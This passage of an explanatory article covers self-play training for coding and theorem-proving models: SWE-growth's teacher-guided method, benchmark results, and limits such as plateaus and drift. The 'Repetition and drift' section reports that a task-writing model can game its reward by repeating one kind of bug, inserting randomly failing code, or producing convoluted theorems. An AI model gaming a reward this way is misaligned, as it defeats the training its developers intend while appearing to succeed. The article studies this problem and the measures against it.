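Many self-made tasks are too hard to learn from. In a preliminary test, *SWE-growth* had an agent attempt each of 63 generated bugs four times. The agent failed every attempt on 47 and passed every attempt on three, so GRPO could learn only from the 13 with mixed results. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 17 of the 47 at least once.

The full method uses that difference between teacher and student. If the student fails all four attempts and the teacher passes at least two, the student imitates the teacher's repairs. The student then tries again, and GRPO trains it on tasks that it solves sometimes but less often than the teacher. The injector earns a reward when its bug is useful for either stage.

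The experiment began with 101 issues from 92 repositories. The researchers restored the repaired code for each issue and had the injector put in a new bug. The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, and none of the training repositories appears in either benchmark:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without this teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
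| Self-play with the teacher's solutions added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| *SWE-growth* | 31.7% | 17.2% |

On Pro, *SWE-growth* scored 2.6 points higher than self-play without a teacher. Simply adding the teacher's solutions to self-play closed less than a third of that gap. *SWE-growth* also benefited from a brief warm-up on trajectories from Kimi K3, another strong model, and reached 30.5% without it.

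The teacher doesn't have to be better overall. Qwen3.5-9B solved 192 of the 731 public Pro tasks, compared with 199 for the student, but it solved some that the student couldn't. After one round with this teacher, the student solved 208 of the 688 tasks that all the models had completed, up from 195. A gain of 13 is small, given that many tasks switch between solved and unsolved from one run to the next. With the stronger teacher, for example, the student gained 65 tasks and lost 44. The trained student also solved 25 tasks that neither original model had, but the untrained student would probably solve some of those if it tried again.

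An independent repetition would also be valuable because it is surprising that such small updates moved the scores by more than a point. The first full round of training consisted of five updates on 36 examples and nine updates of GRPO, using LoRA with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is far lower than usual for LoRA.

### What still comes from outside

None of the repository methods builds its training from the model alone:

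| Method | Code | Check | Other models | Human-made tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Written by the model | Python interpreter | None | None |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real repositories and their history | Project tests | None | None during self-play |
| *Socratic-SWE* | Real repositories | Project tests | Skill extractor, optional | 100 trusted tasks |
| *SWE-growth* | Real repositories | Project tests | Teacher and warm-up model | 101 issues with their patches |

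In Self-play SWE-RL, the model writes the bug and the scripts, but developers wrote the working code that the model has to recover and the tests that define success. When the model undoes a past change, it can also bring back a bug that someone once found and fixed. Self-play is limited by the quality of the tests, so it can't raise verifier precision by itself. It greatly reduces human work, but doesn't eliminate it, because people no longer have to write an issue and prepare a check for every task but still supply the code and tests.

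A developer at the frontier can use these methods because none of them requires a stronger model. They require public repositories and a safe place to run code, which are available to everyone. Self-play SWE-RL produced the largest gain of these methods on repository tasks, with no teacher during the self-play itself.

### Repetition and drift

A task writer can earn its reward without teaching the solver anything new. Wei, Sun and colleagues give the example of long multiplication. Whenever the solver improves, the task writer can add digits to make the problem hard enough again, without ever trying another subject. In a repository, it could keep hiding the same kind of bug more thoroughly. It could also insert code that fails at random, which would hold the solve rate at the ideal level however good the solver became. The researchers therefore advise against letting the task writer fully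 optimise its reward. They recommend keeping it close to its original instructions and drawing on many repositories.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of decay in mathematical proofs checked by the Lean program. One model wrote practice theorems related to unsolved ones, and another tried to prove them. When the writer's reward depended only on the solve rate, it eventually produced long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them joined several alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. The solver had more usable practice problems than before but made slower progress on the targets.

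Repetition can be hard to detect. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that models that write reasoning problems stagnate early, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of variety don't detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) suggests that this is because such measures compare the wording of problems instead of the skills they need, and because they cover only the current batch, so a model can return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds.

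Tasks can also drift away from the bugs that people make. Tests show whether an edit breaks a program, but not whether a programmer would plausibly make that mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model inject and repair bugs in short Python functions. They tested it on 127 programming tasks, each with four bugs from different sources. Self-play raised the average repair rate from 25.8% to 29.1%, but the rate for bugs from human programmers rose early and later fell.

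Choi and colleagues countered this with 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source. They mixed these into the repair practice and gave the injector extra reward for bugs that resembled them, which brought the average to 36.1%. Even 50 reference bugs helped. But most of the benefit was on mistakes in model-written code. The repair rate for one such source rose from 8.7% to 21.3%, while the rate for purely human bugs rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, or about two tasks. The reference bugs clearly improved the training, but these results are weak evidence that they solve the drift from human bugs.

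### How long the gains last

Xiao and colleagues ran their two best methods for five rounds. *Socratic-SWE* gained 1.2 points in the fourth round and 0.4 in the fifth, ending at 52.0%, and Self-play SWE-RL levelled off at 48.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the plateau to the fixed set of repositories, which offered fewer and fewer new weaknesses to target. *SWE-growth* also levelled off. Increasing its starting issues from 101 to 1,000 raised its final score on SWE-bench Pro from 32.0% to 33.3%, while its score on Terminal-Bench fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

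Bailey and colleagues' experiment shows that self-play can continue for much longer under favourable conditions. They added a third role, a frozen copy of the original model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the roughly 3,300 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved with four attempts at each. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Training on self-made tasks can therefore help a model solve problems that it otherwise couldn't.

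The target theorems were essential to this result. When the task writer was neither shown them nor scored for relevance and clarity, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A task writer that saw the targets but was never trained helped only until the solver had mastered the tasks it could write. The score for relevance and clarity mattered less, raising the projected final solve rate from 65.5% to 67.1%.

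Lean also makes self-play easier than a repository does, because any well-formed theorem comes with a perfect check, whereas someone has to write tests for a coding task. Bug injection avoids that problem by reusing existing tests, but it limits the agent to restoring behaviour that a project already had. Building a new feature would require new tests, which the model would also have to write.
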